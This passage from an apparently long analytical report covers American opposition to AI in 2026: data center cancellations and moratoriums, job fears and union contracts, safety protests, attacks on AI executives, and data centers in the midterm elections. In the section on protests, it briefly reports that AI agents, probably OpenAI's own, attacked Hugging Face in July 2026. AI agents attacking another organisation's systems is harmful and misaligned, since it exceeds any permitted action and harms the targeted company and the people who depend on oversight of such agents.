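Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations that followed local opposition. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) puts Heatmap Pro's count at six projects in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025. The 2025 projects would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts. Fortune gives the same figures for those years and more than 20 cancellations for the first quarter of 2026. If the two trackers covered roughly the same projects, those 20-plus cancellations made up a little over a quarter of Data Center Watch's 75 projects, and the rest were on hold.

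Cancellations seem to have accelerated since then. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the value of cancelled projects at about $130 billion for July to September, more than in all of 2025. It also estimates that about half of all projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. Relae, another tracker, also found an increase but gives a lower value for the same three months. It counted 16 projects worth $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) breaks the 16 down into seven formal denials, four zoning bans and five withdrawals by developers.

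| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, via Fortune | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled after opposition | At least 25 | – |
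| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled after opposition | – | At least $260 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped by opposition | 16 | $64 billion |

The dollar figures are the least reliable part of these counts. Heatmap thinks its total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But an announced investment is only a plan, and some of these projects might have failed without any protests. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the 140 projects due to open in 2026 would be late or never open, because of power constraints and equipment shortages as well as opposition. A developer who can't get transformers may use a heated meeting as an excuse to withdraw, and a tracker would probably count the project as stopped by residents.

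Opponents have probably ended several dozen projects in 2026, some of them very large, while most planned projects have continued. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* reports 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, due to begin construction between 2026 and 2030. Heatmap's $260 billion is about 9% of that value, though the two databases may not include the same projects. The loss of compute would be smaller still if developers built the stopped projects elsewhere.

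### State and local pauses

No state legislature had enacted a moratorium on data centers by August 2026, though Maine came close. Its legislature passed a bill in April to pause permits for facilities that draw 20 megawatts or more. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* reports that Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project in the town of Jay, where many residents wanted one. She said she would otherwise have signed it. She did sign a separate law that bars data centers from state tax incentives. Legislators elsewhere have proposed longer halts, including one in Oklahoma that would have lasted until November 2029 but also failed.

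On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more while officials study their effects. The order exempts applications that the state had already accepted as complete, so construction can continue at those sites. The pause will end by July 2027 unless she extends it. The legislature had passed a data center bill in June, but Hochul had not signed it by August.

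In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott froze projects pending an audit. In early October, Heatmap News still described projects in both states as stalled, and it left some of them out of its cancellation figures. The Texas pause may outlast Abbott, because the Democrat who won the governor's race in November had promised to pause or rein in data centers.

Local governments have imposed far more restrictions than states have. Heatmap Pro counts more than 530, including measures short of a ban, while Jefferson Public Radio counts more than 300 bans and moratoriums alone. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that many governments now act before anyone has proposed a project. The cancellation figures don't include projects deterred by these early restrictions, because a developer who goes elsewhere never files a plan. Recorded cancellations could therefore fall even as restrictions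 spread.

### Bills, water and noise

When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the resources data centers use, with 18% naming water and 18% naming energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned effects on local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills.

The complaint about electricity bills has the best evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that in seven states on the PJM regional electricity grid, 130 transmission projects were approved in 2024 solely to connect private data centers, at a total cost of about $4.3 billion. Utilities passed more than 95% of that cost on to all their customers instead of charging the companies that requested the connections. Rogelberg also cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity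 prices by between 6% and 29% by the end of the decade. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage, because they also cover poles, wires and other costs that don't follow the wholesale price.

Individual bills are weaker evidence. At a public event, a resident of Oneonta, New York, blamed data centers for the rise in his bill from $250.13 in October 2025 to $528.57 in July 2026. But he was comparing a mild month with a hot one, and fuel prices and grid repairs also affect what he pays. Data centers could have caused some of the increase, but two bills aren't enough to tell how much.

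Water use varies more from site to site. Facilities that cool their servers with water can consume a lot of it, while closed-loop systems reuse most of theirs. TechSpot reports that critics expect even efficient designs to strain local supplies when built on a large scale. A project might therefore be harmless beside a large river but a serious problem in a dry county, a difference that national averages don't show.

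Noise is even more local, and residents often have to argue about it before anyone has measured it. In Virginia, complaints about noise and environmental damage led a legislator to propose requiring developers to assess the risks to water, farmland, parks and historic sites before they build. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in May 2025 and said such decisions belonged to local governments. After the veto, counties that wanted this evidence had to gather it themselves.

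The promised benefits vary as much as the costs. Among people who would welcome a data center, 55% told Gallup they expected more jobs, but finished data centers employ relatively few people. Tax revenue is a better argument in places like Loudoun County, but a poor one where the state has waived most of it.

### Are people really angry about AI?

Some of the opposition to data centers could come from distrust of AI in general, but growing distrust doesn't seem to explain the recent rise in opposition. In the Annenberg survey, the best test of this idea so far, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points between the spring and summer of 2026, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country stayed about the same, at 42% and then 39%.

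Annenberg's figures give little support to the possibility that people had distrusted AI all along and only discovered in 2026 that they could act on it by opposing data centers. If that were the case, people who dislike AI should oppose data centers more than people who don't. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet heavy users were nearly as likely as non-users to oppose a local data center (60% and 64%). This fits Gallup's finding that, when asked for their reasons, respondents mentioned concerns about AI itself much less often than concerns about resources.

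Distrust of AI probably still helps opponents to organise. Many groups can join a fight over a data center for different reasons. People under 30, who have turned most sharply against AI, are also the most opposed to data centers in Annenberg's survey, at 70%. But most of the anger seems to be about the buildings, so a developer that solved the problem of bills might calm much of it without making anyone trust AI more. A county that bans data centers isn't necessarily taking a position on how companies should test their models.

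### What companies offer their neighbours

President Trump has urged developers to pay communities or individuals a "dividend" in return for local support. Some already offer money. In Pennsylvania, a resident said that developers had offered households $10,000 each to support a project that officials had previously rejected. UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed* reports that some residents thought this was too little given how the facility would affect the area, and that the developers were still pursuing the project. In Loudoun County, Amazon ended its conflict with the county by providing $70 million in land and cash, but it did not get a data center.

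Polls suggest other concessions might do better. Global Strategy Group's *NEW POLL RESULTS* (2026), a memo for the clean energy advocacy group Climate Power, found voters hesitant about data centers in general but receptive to ones that run on wind and solar power. Climate Power had an obvious interest in that result. People may also respond differently to a short survey description than to a real site, where they have to decide whether to believe the company. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) found that Americans would rather leave land undeveloped than have a data center built on it.

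A project in Jay, Maine, won strong local support, but nobody seems to have compared similar towns with and without concessions, so it is hard to say whether companies are offering too little or the wrong things. Paying for grid upgrades at least addresses a specific complaint, while a cash payment may look more like an admission that the project will do harm.

### A protest in Seoul

Residents outside the United States have fought individual data center projects as hard as Americans have. In June 2026, South Korea made AI data centers one of its three main investment priorities. By mid-August, residents of Seoul's Geumcheon district had been protesting for 172 days to get officials to revoke the building permit for an AI data center. Public First called opposition to data centers uniquely American that month, which may be true of national opinion.

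They had not succeeded by then, but they may have made things easier for other neighbourhoods. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* reports that officials announced in July that proposed sites would need the consent of a majority of residents within 200 metres. This gives close neighbours a formal veto, which most Americans don't have. Developers also know exactly whom to persuade. That could be thousands of people in a dense district, but it might be only a handful on the edge of a city, where a company could afford to offer each of them a great deal.

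## What have fears about jobs and about AI itself led people to do?

Fears about jobs and about AI itself have led to strikes, union contracts, small marches and a few violent attacks, but these have had less effect than the fights over data centers. Fear of job loss is the more common of the two. In a Gallup and Bentley University survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Only 6% expected it to create more, according to Semafor. Pew Research Center found that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

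Pessimism about jobs grew fastest among young adults. In Gallup's survey, the share of under-30s expecting job losses rose from 62% to 75% in a year. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Generation Z as the most pessimistic about jobs, though in Pew's and Gallup's surveys young adults have only caught up with older ones. In Gallup's survey, people aged 45 to 59 are more pessimistic than under-30s, with 84% expecting job losses.

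### What has happened to jobs so far

Measured job losses are much smaller than these expectations might suggest. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace. This gap was 15% a year earlier, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

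Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI caused. When the first version of the study appeared in 2025, Google economists blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening well after rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody has yet measured how much.

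Layoff announcements don't show a wave of losses either. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German market report, says the firm counted 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, down 41% from the same months of 2025. Employers attributed 142,393 of those cuts, about a fifth, to AI. The share reached 28% in November, and Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes the firm as saying that insurers and makers of consumer products, as well as technology companies, now cite AI. Unemployment was 4.1% in October. Employers' stated reasons are weak evidence, because a company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating.

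Anger could be greater than the measured losses would suggest for several reasons. The polls cover the next ten or twenty years, so someone can know that unemployment is low and still expect it to rise. The losses so far are also hard to see. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. A graduate who sends out 200 applications and hears nothing does not appear in any count of layoffs. She can't tell whether AI was the reason, but she and her parents may well blame it. That might help explain why people in their late forties and fifties have become so pessimistic even though workers their age show no comparable gap.

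AI executives have themselves encouraged people to expect job losses. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), an essay in the AI and politics newsletter jasmi.news, describes a popular video by Senator Bernie Sanders that consists largely of AI executives talking about the technology. The essay also cites the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people resist technologies that threaten their incomes, as hand-loom weavers resisted the power loom, and accept those that help them do new things. For most workers, AI is so far only a threat to their incomes. But a union that signs a four-year contract has to bargain over what employers might do before it expires, so it can't wait for job losses to appear in the statistics.

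### Strikes and union contracts

Hollywood's writers won the best-known early agreement on AI after a 2023 strike that stalled film and television production for nearly five months. The contract raised pay and set guidelines for the use of AI, and 99% of those voting approved it (Louisville Public Media, 2023). Actors also went on strike that year.

Screenwriters and actors both negotiated new contracts in 2026 without a strike. Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) reports that writers voted 4,282 to 456 for a deal that runs until May 2030. According to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract*, the deal keeps the 2023 protections and requires studios to notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train generative AI. The union can then ask to discuss the license and payment. The Philadelphia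 Inquirer (2026) reports that actors approved a four-year contract that their leaders say protects them against synthetic performers (AI-generated characters).

Of the agreements reached in 2026, the writers' contract comes closest to affecting how companies train AI models. But it only gives the union the right to be told and to ask for talks, not to refuse. A studio can still sell the scripts, and an AI developer that can't get them can train on something else.

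Journalists have had mixed results in seeking protection from AI. Management at the Seattle Times agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories. Staff still picketed the paper in September 2026 because copy editors, photographers and others had no such protection, and they wanted a guarantee that AI would not replace any newsroom job (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*).

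TheWrap's *Reuters Journalists Overwhelmingly Authorize Strike After Year of Contract Negotiations* reports that nearly all of the roughly 300 union members at the news agency Reuters voted in November, and that 94% of those voting authorised a strike. They want human oversight of AI-generated content, compensation for anyone who loses a job to AI, and a share of the money Reuters earns by licensing their work to AI companies. The union says management rejected all of these proposals.

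In most of these disputes, AI protections are one of several demands. Reuters journalists are also fighting over pay, and New York Times Guild members who rallied in May 2026 also wanted better health care and hybrid work (Smith, 2026, *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*). A 94% vote for a strike therefore doesn't show that 94% would strike over AI alone.

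City workers in Oakland, California, won one of the clearest promises about jobs. *Major Oakland union votes to authorize strike amid contentious contract talks* (Russell, 2026) reports that more than 94% of voting members of one large union authorised a strike in October. *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία*, an article on the Greek business site newmoney, says the workers wanted a guarantee that nobody would be laid off or disciplined because of AI, advance notice of new systems, and the right to bargain over their use. It reports that the resulting three-year deal requires the city to retrain or reassign workers whose jobs are at risk from automation instead of laying them off. The union then postponed a strike planned for November 5.

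Pay was also at stake in Oakland. Yassin (2026) reports in *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 11/1/2026* that the city's two largest civilian unions won raises of 2.5%, 2.5% and 4% over three years and defeated a demand that workers cover more of their pension and health costs. The strike threat probably helped win the AI clause, but the city may have found that clause cheaper to concede than the raises, because a promise to retrain people costs little until the city automates their jobs.

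In October 2026, after 14 months of negotiations without a deal, Yale University's clerical and technical workers held their unions' largest rally in decades, partly over AI that is already in use. Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026) reports that the unions accuse Yale of introducing an AI tool, in which it had invested $150 million, without the 90 days' notice that their agreement requires. A library assistant said the new systems compete directly with her work. An assistant in the physics department said that AI tools wrote "word salad" emails and often doubled the work of clerical staff. The second complaint would not show up in employment statistics, because she still has her job.

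Unions have also sought new laws, since most American workers have no union contract. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. Illinois had banned AI therapy in August, protecting therapists' work as well as their patients. At the federal level, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* is one of a series of proposals by labour organisations to give workers more bargaining power as employers adopt AI.

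Not all unions want to resist AI. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes union leaders who have embraced AI and met opposition from their own members. Even the unions that fight hardest mostly bargain over how employers use AI. If they all won, AI companies might sell less to those employers but could still train larger models.

### Protests against advanced AI

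A much smaller movement does want to stop that training. PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law, campaigns to halt the development of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Stop AI opposes the development of superintelligence. In 2025, a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that hunger strikers over climate change had targeted governments, whereas these activists targeted AI companies. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a company could easily ignore a one-day protest.

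In March 2026 Trazzi organised Stop the AI Race, a march in San Francisco that gathered outside Anthropic's office. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to commit to pausing development if everyone else did too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. A council meeting about a single data center in New Brunswick, New Jersey, drew more people.

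That demand may be part of the reason for the low turnout. It makes sense to people who worry that one company's pause would only help its rivals, but it is hard to turn into a slogan. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has offered another explanation, that people who really understand the issue tend not to like protesting. Extinction also seems remote to most people. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which it came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Many Americans tell pollsters that AI could threaten human survival, but few seem worried enough to protest.

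The protesters' warnings gained force in July 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the agents were probably its own. It is unclear whether this and other security incidents that summer drew more people to the protests, because there seem to be no reliable turnout figures for marches after the one in March. Polls give little reason to expect a surge, since the share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast hardly changed between February and late September.

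Some heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown that September. The protesters had asked for something similar, but the incidents are more likely to have prompted those calls than a march of about two hundred people.

### Attacks on people

Early on April 10, 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a document in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The man had written online about the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Within two days, police arrested two more people, reportedly unconnected to him, for shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. Neither attack injured anyone.

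Earlier that month, Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, woke to 13 gunshots at his house and found a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS", according to jasmi.news. He had recently approved a data center in his district. The note suggests a motive but doesn't show who the shooter was, or whether they were connected to the residents who had booed Gibson at a planning meeting.

The suspect in the Molotov attack had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. That is little evidence that he was one of the group's organisers, and a group has little control over who joins an open server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". PauseAI and Stop AI had also condemned violence in late 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that a senior Stop AI member had allegedly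 made.

Some safety organisations have also acted against violent language. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after about two weeks. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut down AI development.

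Many people outside the movement reacted differently to the attacks on Altman. Users on Reddit and Instagram joked about the Molotov cocktail, and one asked where to contribute to bail. Transformer compares these comments to the praise for the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. The comments suggest that hostility to AI executives extends well beyond people who fear extinction, but they can't show how many Americans approve of violence, because people who are appalled have little reason to reply to a joke.

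Violence could also hurt the peaceful groups. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that violence can discredit a whole movement. PauseAI is especially vulnerable because it depends on persuading people that its fears are reasonable. Rogers also said that confrontational tactics sometimes help by drawing attention to an issue. In Britain, activists who blocked major roads to demand home insulation were unpopular, but more moderate groups then made progress on the same issue.

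### Why these campaigns have won less

Opponents of a data center can contest a rezoning vote, but the campaigns over jobs and over AI itself have no equivalent. A union can pressure its members' employer, but that employer is usually a customer of the AI companies. The young people with the clearest measured losses have even less leverage, because they can't strike against a company that never hired them. The marchers outside Anthropic's office could embarrass the company but couldn't withhold anything it needed.

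Data center opponents can have different worries and still make the same request, but people who fear for their jobs and people who fear superintelligence would first have to agree on what to ask for, and their interests can conflict. If Reuters journalists win a share of AI licensing revenue, they will benefit when AI companies pay for more of their work, while PauseAI wants those companies to stop developing more capable models. Transformer finds little cohesion among striking writers, communities that oppose data centers, and safety researchers. Rogers contrasts this with the climate movement, whose members disagree about tactics but share the aim of limiting warming. Safety advocates are divided over whether to join a broader movement.

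jasmi.news argues that people without other leverage may join the fights over data centers. An illustrator who is losing commissions has no say over how an AI company trains its image generator, but she can speak at a zoning hearing for a data center.

Driverless vehicles are an exception among the fights over jobs, because governments can decide whether to allow them on public roads. newmoney reports that public employees in states such as Florida and New York are trying to stop the driverless taxi company Waymo and city authorities from introducing such vehicles. The employees cite safety and jobs, and are modeling their effort on a contract that the Transport Workers Union won in Columbus, Ohio, in 2024.

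## Did the backlash change the 2026 US elections?

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and communities in ten states voted on data centers, nearly always to restrict them. Anger about data centers decided those local votes. It probably helped some Democratic candidates too, but the party would have done well without it, because voters were unhappy about prices and President Trump.

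*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans and now hold 30, their first majority since 2011.

Data centers were an issue in several of those governors' races. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium and beat the Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott. Abbott had said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced a halt to new permits in 2026. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that Hinojosa called this a pause "in name only" and that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some permits. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms called for a pause on construction and won, ending more than two decades of Republican control. *Blue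 Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that Ohio's new Democratic governor also promised a moratorium.

Data centers were also a factor in Ohio's Senate race. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, ran an advertisement calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that Brown won 50% to 45.1%. Earlier in the year, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had warned that data centers were a burden on Husted's campaign.

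### The local ballot measures

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 41 local measures about data centers on the November 3 ballots. Voters favored limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected requiring public hearings on large industrial projects. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives the same result, with all 41 votes counted.

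Ballotpedia's 40 of 41 is the most reliable figure for election day. Other published totals cover different sets of measures. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites Ballotpedia's figure of 46 out of 47, which includes votes from earlier in the year. FOX 2 Detroit's 44 to 1 comes from the consulting firm behind a rival tracker, which followed 45 measures on November 3, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for the progressive media group More Perfect Union, gave 44 of 47, but also said that all but one had passed and that officials were still counting votes on eight.

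Few of these measures were complete bans. Bonatesta lists five complete bans, each covering a single community in California, Florida or Ohio, and twelve partial bans. Elsewhere, voters capped energy use, required a public vote before construction or merely urged officials to act. A partial ban can still exclude the sites frontier developers want most. The most common limit was 25 megawatts, which allows a conventional data center but not the largest campuses, according to National Law Review. Most projects that already have permits will go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

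Organisers presumably chose places where they expected to win, so these communities may be more hostile to data centers than the rest of the country. But they don't seem to have been very unusual. Slade and colleagues count 77% of about 266,000 votes for restrictions, close to the 76% of voters in NBC News' national exit poll who said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

### How much the issue mattered to voters

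The same NBC poll is the main evidence that data centers affected the national result. In the poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, a combined 56% that is widely quoted. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also describes the issue as a major factor for over half of voters, but this may not be independent confirmation because the networks often share their polling. In 2025, the research company SSRS surveyed voters jointly for NBC, CBS and four other news organisations, according to CBS News.

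News organisations also paraphrase the question differently. NBC's figure is usually described as being about "AI and data centers", while CBS refers to "AI data centers". A voter worried about losing her job to a chatbot might answer yes if asked about the first and no if asked about the second.

Voters could call any number of issues important, and many other issues scored higher than AI and data centers. CBS News (2026) reports that about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. In the AP Voter Poll, more than half called corruption crucial, over twice the share who said that about AI and data centers in NBC's poll. When CBS asked voters to pick one issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

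Data centers were also a low priority in September's New York Times/Siena poll. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes a similar pattern in a Marquette poll of Wisconsin, where most voters disliked data centers and many took them into account, but few made them their top issue.

Republicans also had larger problems. Trump's approval stood at 38% in early exit polls, on track for the lowest of any president at a midterm. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), an account of the AP poll, reports that about two-thirds of voters thought his policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those voters backed the Democratic House candidate. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, but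 voters' answers don't support that.

Data centers are hard to separate from the cost of living as an election issue, because many people blame them for higher electricity bills. An Ohio voter whose bill had risen could give either issue as her reason for choosing Brown. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, gave this overlap as the reason when he told FOX 2 Detroit that it was hard to show that data centers directly caused candidates' defeats.

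### Candidates with and without the issue

The best evidence that data centers won votes for Democrats is an August survey of 1,000 adults, which the researchers wrote about in Talking Points Memo. Among opponents of local construction, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat for the House and 25% for the Republican. Some of that gap exists because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers, but the researchers still found a link between opposition and planning to vote Democratic after they controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. However, the factors they list don't include views of Trump or the economy, and people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted the party's position on data centers.

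Lists of winners are weaker evidence. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who campaigned for a federal moratorium, including 17 who took seats from Republicans. Showing that this position helped them win would also require counting the supporters who lost and checking how Democrats who ignored data centers did in similar districts.

Two Texas Republicans, Abbott and Senate candidate Ken Paxton, provide a rough comparison. Both turned against data centers as the backlash grew, and both lost. The issue may not have decided those races, or voters may not have believed the two men had changed their minds.

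Data centers probably mattered most in elections for Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity rates. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) explains that data centers' effect on electricity bills became a central issue in 2025, when Democrats won two of the five seats. Democrats won a third seat in 2026, gaining control for the first time since 1996. But they did well across Georgia that night, and voters angry about their electricity bills may have no view on AI.

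An issue can decide a close race even if it is a priority for few voters. Brown won by 4.9 points, so data centers would account for his whole margin if about one Ohio voter in 40 switched from Husted to him because of them. National polls can neither confirm nor rule out an effect that small. A better test would compare the change in each party's vote near proposed data centers with the change in similar places without one, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

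### The AI super PACs

AI investors and companies spent heavily on the elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that recorded $79 million in spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First (separate from the polling firm of the same name). Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

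The table below compares them, using figures from Stan, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards and more government oversight |
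| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million that its fundraising arm had raised before the election |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

The reported spending totals far more than $79 million, probably in part because the tracker covers only Congress. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governor's race in Florida.

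Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because most of its general election money went to candidates in safe seats. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites a late-October Intercept analysis that found the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The primary effectively decides who wins a safe seat, so a donor who helps a candidate at that stage may still gain a friendly member of Congress.

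Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, the largest sum for a competitive race, to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which side of the industry backed them. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary, kept a competitive seat in Florida. If voters had mainly wanted to punish opponents of regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done clearly better than Leading the Future's, but there is little sign that they did. Many voters probably didn't know who had paid for the advertisements, though, so the results are a weak test of their views on AI.

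Leading the Future may not get what it wanted even from the candidates it backed who won. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose, and Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main Democrats it supported, wants federal guardrails. The network has also lost donors. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. The network can still succeed by blocking bills, which takes fewer allies in Congress than passing them.

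### The New York primary

The two networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

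Leading the Future could claim to have kept a knowledgeable opponent out of Congress, but the man who won was not an ally. It is also unclear whether its advertisements defeated the opponent, since Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him. Voters who cared about AI safety could choose either man, so the result doesn't show how many voters cared about it.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted its campaign to scare legislators away from AI safety. If that was the aim, the campaign had limited success. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in the House with Public First's help. Many other Democrats campaigned against technology companies that autumn, after seeing what happened to Bores.

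### Salience and frontier development

The elections gave most voters little reason to choose between data centers and their other priorities. According to CBS, most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, yet they voted mostly for Republican candidates. People who supported a local restriction were usually already at the polls for other contests, so voting for it took almost no extra effort. Local votes scheduled in Arkansas and North Dakota for December could be a better measure of how much voters care about the issue, if few other contests bring people to the polls.

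Politicians and companies may respond to the apparent lesson of the elections even if data centers changed few results. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told reporters that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. Two days after the vote, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centers need.

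It is much harder to tell from the results whether voters support limits on frontier development. No description of the local measures mentions a limit on how companies train, test or release models. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but someone can believe that and still object to a particular law. CBS found that people who expect harm from AI also tend to oppose local data centers, so some votes against data centers may have reflected a wider distrust of AI. Rutinel made his record on AI laws central to his campaign, but he also ran as a Democrat in a very good year for Democrats.

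The winners had campaigned on different worries. Brown attacked Husted over data centers in a state with rising electricity bills. Jon Ossoff, who won re-election to the Senate in Georgia, used his victory speech to criticise technology executives who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. Representative Greg Casar of Texas promised to protect jobs as well as lives. A Democratic voter might share all of these concerns or care only about electricity bills.

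## What happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island?

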